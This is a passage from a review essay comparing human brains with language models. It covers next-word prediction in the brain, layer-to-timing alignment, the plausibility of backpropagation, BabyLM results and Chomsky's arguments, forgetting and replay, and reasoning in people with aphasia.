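Finally, they replaced the GloVe embeddings with GPT-2's, which change with the context. GPT-2's embeddings predicted activity at 208 electrodes on the left side, including 71 where GloVe's had not. The fit got much worse when the researchers swapped a word's embeddings between the different places it appeared in the story. When they averaged each word's embeddings into one, the fit fell to about the level of GloVe.

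Goldstein and colleagues concluded that brains and language models share three principles: they predict the next word before it arrives, compare the prediction with the actual word, and represent words according to their context. They did not claim that the two do these things in the same way. They called transformers biologically unfeasible because a transformer takes in many words at once, while the brain largely processes speech one word at a time.

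### The same signs in systems that cannot predict

The first of these principles now looks much less secure. *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that neighbouring words in any language are related. When a listener hears "Sherlock Holmes", the brain is responding to "Sherlock" half a second before "Holmes" begins. Because "Holmes" so often follows "Sherlock", a regression can use the embedding of "Holmes" to predict that response, even if the brain has not yet anticipated "Holmes".

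The size of such an effect is easy to estimate in a simple case. Suppose a feature of a word correlates at 0.4 with a feature of the word before it, and the earlier word's feature correlates at 0.3 with the brain's response to that earlier word. If there is no other connection, the later word's feature will correlate with the earlier response at 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. This looks as if the brain is predicting the later word, but only the regression uses the link between the words.

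Schönmann and colleagues tested the idea by looking for two "hallmarks of prediction" that researchers had taken from the podcast study. The first is that a word's embedding predicts brain activity from before the word begins, and the second is that this prediction is more accurate for predictable words. They first confirmed that both hallmarks occur in magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Their main recordings came from three people who each listened to about ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories, more than 85,000 words.

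They then replaced the brain recordings with representations that cannot predict anything. One analysis used the fixed embedding of whichever word the listener was hearing at each moment. Another used the sound of the speech, described by its overall loudness and its loudness in eight bands of pitch. Both hallmarks still appeared in each analysis. The second hallmark has a simple explanation, since predictable words have strong ties to the words before them.

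The usual corrections failed too. Removing repeated pairs of words made no difference to either system. A stricter method, residualisation, predicts each embedding from the one before it and keeps only the remainder. As intended, these remainders could no longer predict earlier embeddings, but they could still predict the sound of the earlier speech. An embedding omits some information about a word, such as how it sounds, so removing what one embedding shares with the next leaves other links between the two words. As long as the remainder still identifies the word, the regression can find those links.

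A second set of recordings supports the same conclusion. In these, 27 people listened to computer-generated speech altered to be less natural. The advantage for predictable words was missing from both the brain data and the sound. If the brain's predictions produced the advantage, there would be no particular reason for it to disappear from both.

Schönmann and colleagues also found both hallmarks in the sound and the word embeddings of the monkey podcast, and again the corrections did not remove them. They didn't reanalyse the test with GPT-2's wrong predictions, but I think the same objection applies. GPT-2 predicted those words from the words before them, so their embeddings are bound to be related to the earlier part of the sentence, and an unexpected word's embedding is less closely related to it. GPT-2's prediction should therefore fit the earlier brain activity better than the actual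 word does, whether or not the listener made the same prediction.

None of this rules out prediction in the brain. Schönmann and colleagues accept that reading times and brain activity after a word differ depending on whether the word was expected. One of their reviewers asked whether any early activity remains once the links between words are accounted for. The team replied that no adjustment of the embeddings can settle this, because the links are in the recorded signal too. As a benchmark, they propose counting early activity as evidence of prediction only if the embeddings predict it better than they predict a passive system such as the sound.

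Their own recordings did not pass this test. But MEG is noisier than a sound file, so a brain that did predict could easily fail it. Electrodes inside the skull give a clearer signal and would make the comparison fairer.

### Does the early activity resemble the later response?

Prediction could mean that the brain activates its representation of a word before the person hears it. The activity before "monkeys" should then resemble the activity that hearing "monkeys" causes. *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (Azizpour, Westner and colleagues, 2026) tested this using the same three Sherlock Holmes listeners and the recordings from the monkey podcast.

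They too found that embeddings predicted activity up to about a second before a word began. To remove the influence of earlier words, they went back eight words, about two seconds of speech, instead of one. The early effect hardly changed, but it became slightly weaker when they also removed repeated pairs of words.

Next they fitted the weights at one moment and tested them at another, a method called temporal generalisation. If the brain represents "monkeys" in the same way before and after the word begins, weights fitted 300 milliseconds after the start, when the fit was best, should also work before the word begins. The weights did so only in a short window just before the word, which could account for no more than about 400 milliseconds of the early effect. When the researchers removed from the early activity whatever it shared with the later activity, this overlap disappeared but most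 of the early effect remained. They concluded that the early effect is not the brain activating the next word in advance.

The journal eLife published the paper with its reviewers' comments, which called the evidence for this strong conclusion "incomplete". One reviewer pointed out that a prediction of a word need not look like the response to the word itself. In Rao and Ballard's model of vision, for instance, some cells carry predictions and others carry errors. The early activity could be a prediction in a different code, which changes when the word arrives. Azizpour and colleagues agreed that temporal generalisation only rules out the brain using the same code before and after the word arrives.

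They pointed to another of their tests, which assumes no particular code and returns to a 2023 study by Charlotte Caucheteux and colleagues. That study used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, while people listened to stories. Adding the embeddings of upcoming words improved the prediction of brain activity, and frontal areas seemed to predict further ahead than areas that handle sound. Many people read this as evidence that the brain predicts several words ahead. But fMRI is slow, so the researchers had averaged their embeddings over scans of a second and a half, each covering about eight words. This makes it hard to separate a prediction from a word that the person has just heard.

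MEG and electrodes don't have this problem. Azizpour and colleagues report that in those recordings, adding the embedding of the next word did not help until about 250 milliseconds after the current word began. The next word began after about 230 to 240 milliseconds on average, so its embedding helped only once the person was hearing it. Adding earlier words did help, which suggests that the brain keeps processing a word while the next one arrives.

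This is better evidence against prediction than the mismatch between codes, but the test may not be very sensitive. Suppose that the current word's embedding has a correlation of 0.10 with the activity, the next word's has 0.03, and the two explain separate parts of the activity. Their combined correlation would be √(0.10² + 0.03²), or about 0.104. An improvement that small would be hard to see in a graph, and one reviewer complained that the paper lacked significance tests. The two results are also in some tension, because if the next word's embedding predicts activity before the word begins, it should add at least a little to the current word's. The researchers promised to add the significance tests and to give the language model a longer context than the 50 tokens they had used.

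### Prediction within a phrase

Another approach is to measure how closely the brain's response after each word follows a model's predictions. In "The tired children went to bed", the word "children" completes a phrase, which linguists call a constituent, and "went" starts a new one. In *Chunking Constrains Prediction during Language Comprehension*, Zou, Poeppel and Ding (2025) asked whether the brain predicts equally well in both positions.

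Three MEG experiments tested how strongly the brain's response depends on the surprisal of each morpheme, the smallest unit of meaning, such as either part of "teapot". Each additional bit of surprisal raised the response significantly more within a phrase than at the start of the next, and the difference depended on how certain the boundary between the phrases was. Recordings from electrodes implanted in people listening to English stories showed the same result.

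The Ernst Strüngmann Institute in Frankfurt, one of Zou's two institutions, explains this as a compromise. People, unlike transformers, have limited working memory, so the brain groups words into larger units and saves effort by predicting less precisely from one unit to the next. On this account, people still use some earlier context across a boundary, but they get less out of it.

The result fits what reading experiments have shown about human memory, and it doesn't depend on activity before the word, so the objection from Schönmann and colleagues doesn't apply. But as with the N400, a response to surprisal needn't mean that the brain predicted the word. Listeners also have to finish processing one phrase as the next begins, and this extra work might hide part of the effect of surprisal. The effect of the boundary's certainty makes it more likely that phrase structure is involved, but it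 doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

In the experiments, the brain's responses followed next-word surprisal, but more closely at some points in a sentence than at others. This supports a weaker claim than the one in the institute's summary, which says that the brain "is not a 'next-word-prediction' machine". Anyone who thinks that listeners predict each word as a language model does, making equal use of all the preceding words, has to explain why the responses vary in this way.

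### Why do language models fit the brain at all?

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with several sets of brain recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to fit the recordings better, while skill at other language tasks made little difference. On one set of fMRI recordings, the best models came close to the noise ceiling, the estimated best fit possible given the noise in the data. The researchers took these results as a sign that the human language system is also built for prediction.

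In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues showed that much of the near-perfect fit came from how researchers had divided the data. The fMRI signal changes slowly, so neighbouring sentences get similar recordings. When test sentences are chosen at random, many of them are right next to sentences used for fitting. With the data divided this way, a simple model given only information about which sentences were close together in the experiment predicted the recordings better than the language models did.

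Goldstein and colleagues also assigned words to the training and test sets at random. Azizpour and colleagues kept separate stretches of the story for testing and still found that embeddings predicted brain activity, including activity before the word began. So the main result of Goldstein and colleagues is not just a product of the random assignment, though the size of the effect might be.

Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth proposed another possible explanation in 2024 for the link between predicting words and fitting the brain. They argued that a model that learns to predict text discovers many useful features of language, and that these features are what fits the brain. Features from systems trained for other tasks, such as translation, also fit well. Within a single model, the layers that are best for predicting the next word are not the layers that fit the brain best, although we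 would expect them to be the same if the brain and the model shared the objective of predicting words.

The features that produce the match, whatever they are, have to come from language. Parra compared text-trained models with three transformers trained on protein sequences, using fMRI recordings of six people who read 243 sentences. The protein models scored 0.03 or less on matching the recordings, while the weakest text model scored 0.23. So neither the transformer's design nor the training task is enough to produce a match.

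This rules out the explanation that any large network would fit the data given enough free weights. It is a modest result, though, because a model that has never seen a word should do badly on sentences. Both the protein models and the text models in this comparison had learned to fill in hidden tokens, not to predict the next one, so the result shows that exposure to text matters but can't show that next-word prediction does. Parra found that models trained to predict the next word fitted better than those trained to fill in gaps, with top scores of 0.65 and 0.46, but the models also differed in size and training text.

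### Layers and timing

Researchers can also look for a shared process by comparing the order of events. A transformer handles each word in a series of layers, and the brain handles it over several hundred milliseconds. If both go through similar stages, early layers should match early activity and deep layers should match late activity.

In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025), Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues looked for this pattern in 22 models, using brain recordings from the same three Sherlock Holmes listeners. They ran the regression in the other direction, predicting a model's activity from the brain's. For nine layers of each model, they found the moment when the match was best. The correlation between a layer's depth and that moment averaged 0.99 across nine models. Untrained models showed no such order. HealthDay's *Study Finds Human Language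 Processing Mirrors How AI Understands Words* (2026) describes a similar finding from people who listened to a story.

The order depended on the model's size and on how much text it could see:

| Model or words tested | Correlation between layer depth and timing |
|---|---|
| Smallest model in one family (14 million adjustable numbers) | 0.44, not significant |
| Largest model in that family (12 billion) | 0.96 |
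| Llama 3.2, seeing almost no context | 0.19, not significant |
| Llama 3.2, seeing 1,000 words | 0.93 |
| Quarter of words that were most predictable | 0.92 |
| Quarter of words that were least predictable | 0.83 |

The first two rows contrast with the evidence from reading, where larger models predicted people's reading times worse. Both findings can be right because they use different measures from the model. Reading times are predicted from the probability a model gives to each word, which is a poor guide when the model has learned a fact the reader doesn't know, such as that Elvis was born in Tupelo. Brain recordings are compared with the model's internal activity, and a larger model may well represent what a sentence is about more accurately, even if it has learned more facts than the reader. The gains from both size and context levelled off, with little improvement beyond about 50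 words of context.

The last two rows matter most for the question of prediction. If the shared order came from predicting the next word, it should be weaker for words that neither the model nor the listener could have expected. It was slightly weaker for those words, but the difference was not significant. Models that read in both directions, and so don't learn by predicting the next word, matched brain activity about as well overall as next-word models but showed much less of the shared order.

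I would be careful with the figure of 0.99, because it comes from three people and measures only whether nine layers come in the right sequence, not how much of the brain's activity the models account for. The match could also arise without shared stages. The listeners heard a new word roughly every quarter of a second, so activity 400 milliseconds after one word begins is partly a response to the next. Deep layers contain more information about the next word, because the model is about to predict it, and they could match later brain activity for that reason alone. Sorting words by how predictable they were doesn't rule this out, because this explanation depends on how predictable the following word was.

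Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, found no such order when they looked at places in the brain instead of moments in time. They used fMRI recordings of people listening to *The Little Prince*, 49 in English, 35 in Mandarin and 28 in French. Earlier studies had reported that deeper layers match areas that do more complex processing, but in this study the map of well-predicted areas stayed much the same from layer to layer. The map was also similar in all three languages, so the match is unlikely to depend on the quirks of one language or group of listeners.

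Embeddings that change with context didn't consistently fit the brain recordings better than fixed ones, though they did add some information of their own. Yang and colleagues also compared how the fit changed across layers with how surprisal and intrinsic dimensionality changed. Intrinsic dimensionality is roughly the smallest number of dimensions needed to describe a layer's activity, and it falls when a model compresses information. Neither measure changed in the same way as the fit to the brain. If prediction or compression explained the match, at least one of them should have.

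This conflicts with Raugel and colleagues less than it seems to. The scans were two seconds apart, too slow to show a sequence that is over in half a second, and the researchers averaged the activity within 416 large regions, which could hide differences between small neighbouring areas. The study's main models also read in both directions, and Raugel and colleagues found a weaker order in models of that type, although this study's result seems to hold for next-word models as well. Both studies agree that how predictable a word is doesn't explain why the models fit the brain, which counts against the simplest version of the prediction argument.

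### What a correlation says about mechanism

When a weighted sum of a model's activity predicts the brain's activity, the model and the brain contain some of the same information about the words, but they may not have got it in the same way. The sound of the podcast also contains information about its words, even though sound doesn't process language.

*Beyond next-word prediction*, a 2026 preprint, describes two main views of where the shared information comes from. One is that models and people are sensitive to the same statistical patterns in language. The other is that both, at least in part, come to represent language in the same way, for example by building phrases out of words. A correlation between brain recordings and a language model fits either view, or a mixture of the two, since a system that builds phrases will pick up statistical patterns as a result.

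Comparing rival models is more informative than scoring one model alone. For example, GPT-2's embeddings fit better when they belong to the right place in the story, which shows that activity in these areas depends on context and not only on the word. But every serious theory of how people understand sentences predicts this, including those with grammatical rules and symbols, so it is poor evidence for the transformer in particular. To support the claim that people and models take the same steps, a finding would have to contradict a rival theory of language.

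The order of the layers comes closest to showing that the brain and a language model do "the same kind of computation", because it concerns steps, which is what people usually mean by that. But it may only mean that both systems identify a word before they relate it to its context, and it's hard to think of a system that could do the reverse.

Antonello recommends adding experiments that intervene, because encoding results are correlational and can't establish a cause alone. Researchers can already intervene on models. Swapping Texas for California inside Claude supported the proposed mechanism because the answer changed in the way that mechanism required. Nobody can make such a swap in a living brain, but researchers can change what people read. In 2024 Greta Tuckute and colleagues used an encoding model to select new sentences predicted to raise or lower activity in the brain's language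 areas. When new participants read them, activity rose or fell as predicted. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation with existing recordings, because the predictions could have failed on sentences nobody had tried. The experiment still tests only predictions of how strongly the brain will respond, not the steps by which the brain or the model processes a sentence.

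## How brains and language models learn

Developers train a language model by backpropagation on far more words than anyone could hear in a lifetime, and they usually stop changing its weights before the public uses it. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction as many words, by a method neuroscientists have not yet identified, and keeps learning throughout life.

### Sharing out the blame

When a network makes a mistake, a learning method has to determine which weights to change, in which direction and by how much. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Backpropagation solves it by working backwards from the error.

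A network with two weights in a row is enough to show how. An input of 1 passes through a first weight of 2, so the middle unit has an activity of 2. This passes through a second weight of 3, which makes the output 6. Suppose the output should have been 10, so that it falls short by 4. With a learning step of 0.01, the changes are:

second weight: 0.01 × shortfall × middle activity = 0.01 × 4 × 2 = 0.08

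first weight: 0.01 × (shortfall × second weight) × input = 0.01 × (4 × 3) × 1 = 0.12

The first weight changes by more because the second weight triples whatever it contributes. The next output is 2.12 × 3.08, or about 6.5, and the cycle repeats. (Units with a curved response add a factor for the slope of the curve.)

Backpropagation finds the changes to all of a model's weights with one pass forward and one pass back. A cruder method, which *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016) calls the "twiddle" algorithm, would nudge one weight, check whether the error shrinks, and then move on to the next. With that method, a model the size of Kimi K3 would need trillions of trial runs for a single round of changes.

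### Why this looks hard for a brain

The right change to the first connection depends on two values from elsewhere in the network, the error at the output and the strength of the second connection. A synapse can respond to the two cells it joins and to the chemicals around it, but nobody has found a separate pathway that brings each synapse its own error. Synapses also pass signals in one direction, so the error would have to return along other connections with exactly the same strengths as the forward ones. Researchers call the need for these matching strengths the weight transport problem. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), cells in the cortex connect in both directions more often than they would by chance, but the two connections don't match precisely in strength or even in sign.

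*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) adds that real neurons spike, whereas backpropagation needs the smooth activation functions of artificial units. Backpropagation also works in two phases and has to store the activity from the forward pass until the error comes back, while a brain has to keep perceiving as it learns.

### Ways round the problem

In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (2016), Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues sent the errors back through fixed random weights instead of weights that matched the forward connections, and networks with several layers still learned.

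The two-weight network shows how this can work even from a bad start. Suppose the shortfall returns through a fixed weight of −1 instead of 3. The first weight now moves the wrong way, from 2 down past 0, and the output sinks to about −6. But once the middle unit's activity is negative, the second weight starts to fall, and eventually it turns negative too. The second weight has then adapted to the feedback: it has the same sign as the −1, so the first weight is now moving the right way. The network settles with weights of about −4 and −2.5, which multiply to 10.

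Other methods make the forward and return connections change in step until they match. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (2026) points out that nobody knows how noisy, irregular tissue would keep two separate sets of changes equal. In a 2020 review, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues suggested that the brain might use changes in cells' activity instead of separate error signals. Feedback from higher areas would shift a cell's activity slightly, and the difference between its activity with and without that feedback would determine how its synapses change.

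In *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) instead simulated a cortex with one group of cells for content and another for errors. They based the connections between areas on the visual cortex of macaques. The model learns continuously, without separate phases, and did about as well as ordinary networks on tasks such as recognising digits. It kept learning when they added many areas, whereas models that compute errors in the cells' branches failed with more than two. However, the model depends on error cells in the upper layers of the cortex, and researchers who study predictive processing can't yet say which cells compute errors.

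*Diffusing Blame* (2026) cites a 2018 finding that biologically motivated algorithms generally perform poorly on tasks harder than simple benchmarks. Recognising digits is also much simpler than learning a language. The simulations make it plausible that a brain could do something like backpropagation, but only animal experiments can show whether brains do.

### Teaching signals in mice

Neuroscientists already know of one teaching signal, the release of dopamine. Sejnowski describes the basal ganglia as learning by the same method as AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. The method, temporal difference learning, uses the error

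error = reward + reward expected from now on − reward expected a moment ago

If an animal expects 3 drops of juice, then reaches a place where it has received none but now expects 5, its prediction error is 0 + 5 − 3 = 2, and it becomes more likely to repeat the action that led there. *Distributed representations of temporally accumulated reward prediction errors in the mouse cortex* (2025) reports that some cells in mice come to track such errors as the animals learn, and that some of these cells add up errors over several steps. Reinforcement learning in language models relies on related ideas.

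Dopamine reaches large groups of cells at once, regardless of what each cell contributed. The neuroscientist Mark Harnett calls learning from this kind of shared signal effective but inefficient, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' account of his team's work. Backpropagation gives each unit its own error, and his team looked for something similar in mice.

Nobody knows what a given neuron contributes to, say, playing the piano. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by assigning the contributions themselves. They chose eight or ten cells in the cortex of each of six mice and linked them by computer to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in half of the cells turned the stripes towards a target angle, and activity in the other half turned them away. The mouse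 got sugar water when the stripes reached the target. Over two weeks the mice improved, mainly by reducing activity in the cells that turned the stripes the wrong way.

The signal differed between the two halves, whereas a broadcast signal would have been the same for both. The researchers compared activity in each cell's outer branches with activity near its body. When the error was shrinking, the branches of the helpful cells were relatively more active and those of the unhelpful cells relatively less. When the error was growing, the pattern reversed. This happened in all six mice. When the researchers used light in other mice to switch on inhibitory cells that quieten these branches, the signals disappeared and the mice learned less well.

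This is the best evidence so far that a cortex tailors teaching signals to single cells, but it is not yet evidence of backpropagation. The signals followed how fast the error was changing, not its size, and Francioni and colleagues can't say whether the signals pass from one layer to another. The chosen cells controlled the screen directly, so no signal had to travel back through several stages, which is the hard part of backpropagation. The light also made the cells less active, which could have disrupted learning in other ways. But *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* cites separate experiments in which feedback from the cortex guided learning in the hippocampus, also through the outer branches.

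### Fifteen trillion words and a hundred million

Oh and Linzen estimate that a typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while developers trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion. At the child's rate of roughly 23,000 words a day, encountering 15 trillion words would take 1.8 million years.

Children learn from much more than words. Oh and Linzen point out that most people probably learn that bananas are yellow by seeing them. Sejnowski suggests that babies may learn how causes work by making predictions and watching what happens as they act. A child who repeatedly drops a spoon sees the results of her own actions, which reading can't provide. Sight can't fully explain how children learn language, though, since children born blind also learn to talk.

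Evolution also contributes to human language. Sejnowski recalls a debate in which the linguist Noam Chomsky argued for an innate "language organ" found only in humans, and the biologist Sydney Brenner replied that evolution might instead have switched off something that blocks language in chimpanzees. Erich Jarvis later found a gene that suppresses direct connections to the vocal muscles. It is inactive in the relevant brain area of songbirds and humans, but not of chimpanzees. Sejnowski thinks language evolved from older systems for sensing and moving.

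The human genome is about 3 billion letters long, or 6 billion bits. That is far too little to list the strength of every connection in the brain, so evolution can't have supplied anything like a pretrained model, though it could have supplied preferences about what to attend to and which patterns to try first.

### The poverty of the stimulus

Chomsky has argued since the 1960s that such preferences must include some specific to language. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, set out his argument, which comes to this:

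1. The speech a child hears fits an unlimited number of grammars.
2. Children nevertheless settle on grammars with the same complex rules.
3. Statistical learning from examples alone could not pick out those grammars.
4. So children start with innate constraints on what a grammar can be, which Chomsky called Universal Grammar.

The usual example is how English forms questions. "The man is happy" becomes "Is the man happy?" A child could conclude that the first "is" moves to the front, or that the "is" of the main clause does. Both rules work for simple sentences, but the first turns "The man who is tall is happy" into "Is the man who tall is happy?" Children hardly ever make that mistake, although they seldom hear the sentences that would show the first rule is wrong.

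Large language models form such questions correctly even though nobody built grammar into them. This refutes the claim that the rules can't be learned from any amount of text. But step 3 is about what a child hears, so a fair test would train a model on a similar number of words.

### What models learn from 100 million words

The BabyLM challenge, which limits models to 100 million words and ten passes through the text, provides that test. The main grammar test, BLiMP, gives a model pairs such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks" and counts how often the correct sentence gets the higher probability. In Bazin and colleagues' review, the best model chose correctly 81 per cent of the time after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million, compared with roughly 90 per cent for individual people. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues,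 2025) reports that some small models came close on this test to a Llama model with 70 billion adjustable numbers.

Other abilities lag far behind grammar. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) gives these percentages for two models under the 2026 rules, one of them a standard GPT-2 design and the other a model that learns how to split words into tokens:

| Test | Chance | GPT-2 design | Model that learns its own tokens |
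|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 50 | 74.7 | 78.2 |
| Basic knowledge of the world | 50 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
| Which objects are in which box after several moves | 20 | 16.9 | 22.3 |
| Whether a made-up kind of thing inherits its category's properties | 50 | 55.9 | 57.8 |

*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a score of 59.5 on the world-knowledge test, the highest at the time of writing. Its standard GPT-2 model tended to learn words in the opposite order to children, and one of the new models showed no reliable relation to children's order. Charpentier and colleagues mention a study in which models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation.

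Small models also do poorly on the constructions Chomsky's argument relies on. Bazin and colleagues report that a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent on a test of these constructions and was hardly better than chance at forming questions. Training on more text, up to 50 million words, did not improve the results on questions. In another study, models trained on speech recorded around children did not learn the main-clause rule.

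The small models' successes don't particularly favour next-word prediction either. The 86 per cent came from a model that learned partly by filling in hidden words, while the best pure next-word model reached 75 per cent. Whether the models trained on speech to children or Wikipedia made little difference, which suggested to Bazin and colleagues that models and infants compute differently. But BLiMP mostly tests constructions found in any text, so it may be poor at detecting what speech to children teaches.

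In the 2025 challenge, the only entry that learned from images scored below the organisers' own models, and models that could get feedback from a larger "teacher" model generally did worse than those that only read. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning team, limited to 102 million words, had its model predict pinyin, the Roman spelling of a character's sound, as well as the text.

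Bazin and colleagues conclude that these results neither refute Chomsky nor prove him right, which seems correct. The models' failures show that these learners need something besides 100 million words, but that could be an inborn grammar, a general preference for nested structure, or experience of the things people talk about.

### Impossible languages

Chomsky's second argument is that language models would learn "impossible" languages as readily as English. In every known language, grammatical rules depend on how words group into phrases, never on counting positions. Linguists therefore call a language impossible if, for example, its verb endings always come four words after the verb. If Chomsky is right, the models' success with English does little to explain why human languages are the way they are.

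In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on altered versions of English, including some with shuffled words and others with counting rules, and found that the models learned these less well than English. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a similar difference in new experiments.

*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) replies that the hard languages in this research are merely more complex or random. This is true of the shuffled ones. Ten words have 3,628,800 possible orders, so shuffling a ten-word sentence at random can add nearly 22 bits of surprisal that no learner could remove. The models' poor scores on such text are therefore not evidence about their preferences. The linguist Tim Hunter also objected in 2025 that Kallini's team had not tested the counting rules against comparable rules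 based on phrases.

Tests in several languages have not settled whether language models learn real languages more easily than "impossible" ones, which are made by altering real languages. In *Anything Goes?* (2025), GPT-2 usually learned a real language better than altered versions of it, although the gap was smaller when the change only shuffled nearby words. Comparisons across languages showed no clear boundary, and some real languages were harder to learn than some impossible ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) also found no consistent boundary, and its models often did better on the impossible version.

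The evidence about people is also incomplete. People can learn artificial rules as puzzles, but *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) reports that researchers have observed less activity in the brain's language areas when people process impossible structures. On present evidence, models have some preference for real languages, but it doesn't match the line linguists draw between possible and impossible human languages.

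### Fixed weights and sleep

A released model's weights usually stay fixed, so what it learns from a conversation is held only in its context, the text it is processing. That information is lost when the conversation ends unless other software saves notes and adds them to the next one. Even with fixed weights, a large model can learn a new task from a few examples in its context. Charpentier and colleagues found no robust version of this ability in the small BabyLM models, and they cite evidence that the mechanism behind it develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which a child would need at least 300 years to hear.

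In some ways a released model is like Henry Molaison, an American patient who lost most of both hippocampi in an operation in 1953. He could hold a conversation but soon forgot that it had happened. Yet he got better with practice at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, so even his brain kept changing with experience.

Engineers have a good reason to freeze the weights, because training on new examples alone can erase what a model learned earlier. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. For example, a unit with two inputs might learn to answer 1 when both inputs are 1, using weights of 0.5 and 0.5. If it is then trained only to answer 0 when just the first input is 1, the first weight falls to 0, and the unit's answer to the old example drops to 0.5. Alternating between the two examples during training would have produced weights of 0 and 1, which satisfy both.

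Brains may keep new learning from erasing old learning by replaying old examples. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that when cells in a rat's hippocampus had fired together while the rat explored, they tended to fire together again in the sleep that followed. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues interrupted the bursts of activity in which replay occurs, and their rats learned a maze more slowly. Replay is also relevant to BabyLM's ten passes through the text. The organisers once defended repetition by saying that people go on learning from their memories, and Bazin and colleagues complain that they gave no justification. Replay provides some justification, although nothing suggests that a child replays every sentence word for word.

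*The brain as a blueprint* (2025) lists the separation of training from use as one reason backpropagation seems implausible in brains. Some engineers are trying to build models that keep learning during use. Titans, a 2025 design by Google researchers, has a memory module whose weights change as it reads, and change most when the text is surprising. The same year, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write its own training examples from new text and then train on them. The model learned new facts this way, but it got worse at earlier material as the updates accumulated.

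### Which differences are differences of kind?

A difference between children and language models is only one of degree if changing an amount would remove it. BabyLM has equalised the most obvious amount, the quantity of text, but the models still can't form questions reliably. So some of the difference must lie in what else children experience or in what they start with. If Chomsky is right that children are born with grammar, that is a difference of kind, but experiments can't yet separate the effects of what is inborn from those of experience.

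Developers choose to freeze a model's weights after training, and the network would keep learning if they let it. Better protection against forgetting could remove this difference between models and brains. Backpropagation may also be closer to what brains do than Crick, one of its earliest critics, thought. If the signals in the mouse experiment also pass between brain areas, brains and models would both send individual units errors tailored to them, though by different routes.

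A child's learning differs in kind from a model's pretraining because the child's actions change what there is to learn from. When a child says "ba" and points, somebody may hand over a ball, say its name, or ask what the child wants. A model's predictions in pretraining never change what it reads next, and no amount of recorded text can change that. Reinforcement learning does give models consequences of their own actions, but after pretraining and for goals that developers choose. To the extent that a model learns from those consequences, it is no longer learning only by predicting the next token.

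## Thinking without words and reasoning step by step

A stroke can destroy most of a person's language without destroying their ability to reason, so human thinking can't consist only of predicting words. It could still consist of predicting something else, such as images or inner states, but that is hard to test until someone specifies what the brain predicts. Developers have trained language models to write out their working at length before they answer. These models tend to write more on problems that take people longer, but this is only weak evidence that models and people solve them in the same way.

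### People who reason without language

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews cases of people who lost much of their vocabulary and grammar but could still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes, find their way around and work out what another person believes.

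Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested the logical reasoning of two such people, aged 78 and 50, who had extensive damage to the left side of the brain. Both scored at or near chance on several grammar tests and had great difficulty telling who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". In one task, they saw one list of numbers turn into another and had to find the rule. For example, 5 7 became 7 5 7, and 6 8 became 8 6 8, which suggests that the rule copies the last number to the front. One found 19 of 25 rules and the other 39 of 40, which is about as well as people without brain damage did. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, they could explain their rules with gestures or sketches. They also completed 25 and 26 of 30 patterns of shapes. Only about 1 and 4 per cent of people their age, respectively, would score higher.

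Kean and colleagues also scanned healthy adults. They located each person's language areas by comparing activity during sentences with activity during lists of made-up words, then compared harder reasoning with easier reasoning. Given that a heavy box is never empty, it is easy to see that if this box is heavy, it isn't empty, and harder to see that if it is empty, it isn't heavy. The language areas responded to both kinds of argument, because people had to read them, but no more strongly to the harder kind. Finding number rules raised activity there slightly, but the effect of reading sentences was over four times as large.

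The reasoning activated other parts of the brain. Finding rules activated the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that respond to many difficult tasks, but evaluating the arguments about blocks and their properties activated different areas. So even logical reasoning doesn't seem to be a single process in the brain.

Fedorenko and colleagues describe the language areas as "largely 'silent'" during every kind of thought that researchers have tested, including arithmetic and reading computer code. That may be slightly too strong. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (2021) reports that these areas do respond when people make sense of events without words, though people can do this without them. Patients with damage to these areas are therefore better evidence than scans, which can show that an area is active but not whether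 people need it.

*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) reports that people with worse aphasia also tend to do worse on complex reasoning tasks, including puzzles about patterns of shapes. Kean and colleagues reply that the language areas lie close to areas for other abilities, so a stroke often damages both. They are right that such a correlation can't show that reasoning needs language. If reasoning needed language, nobody with severe aphasia would reason normally, but a few people clearly do.

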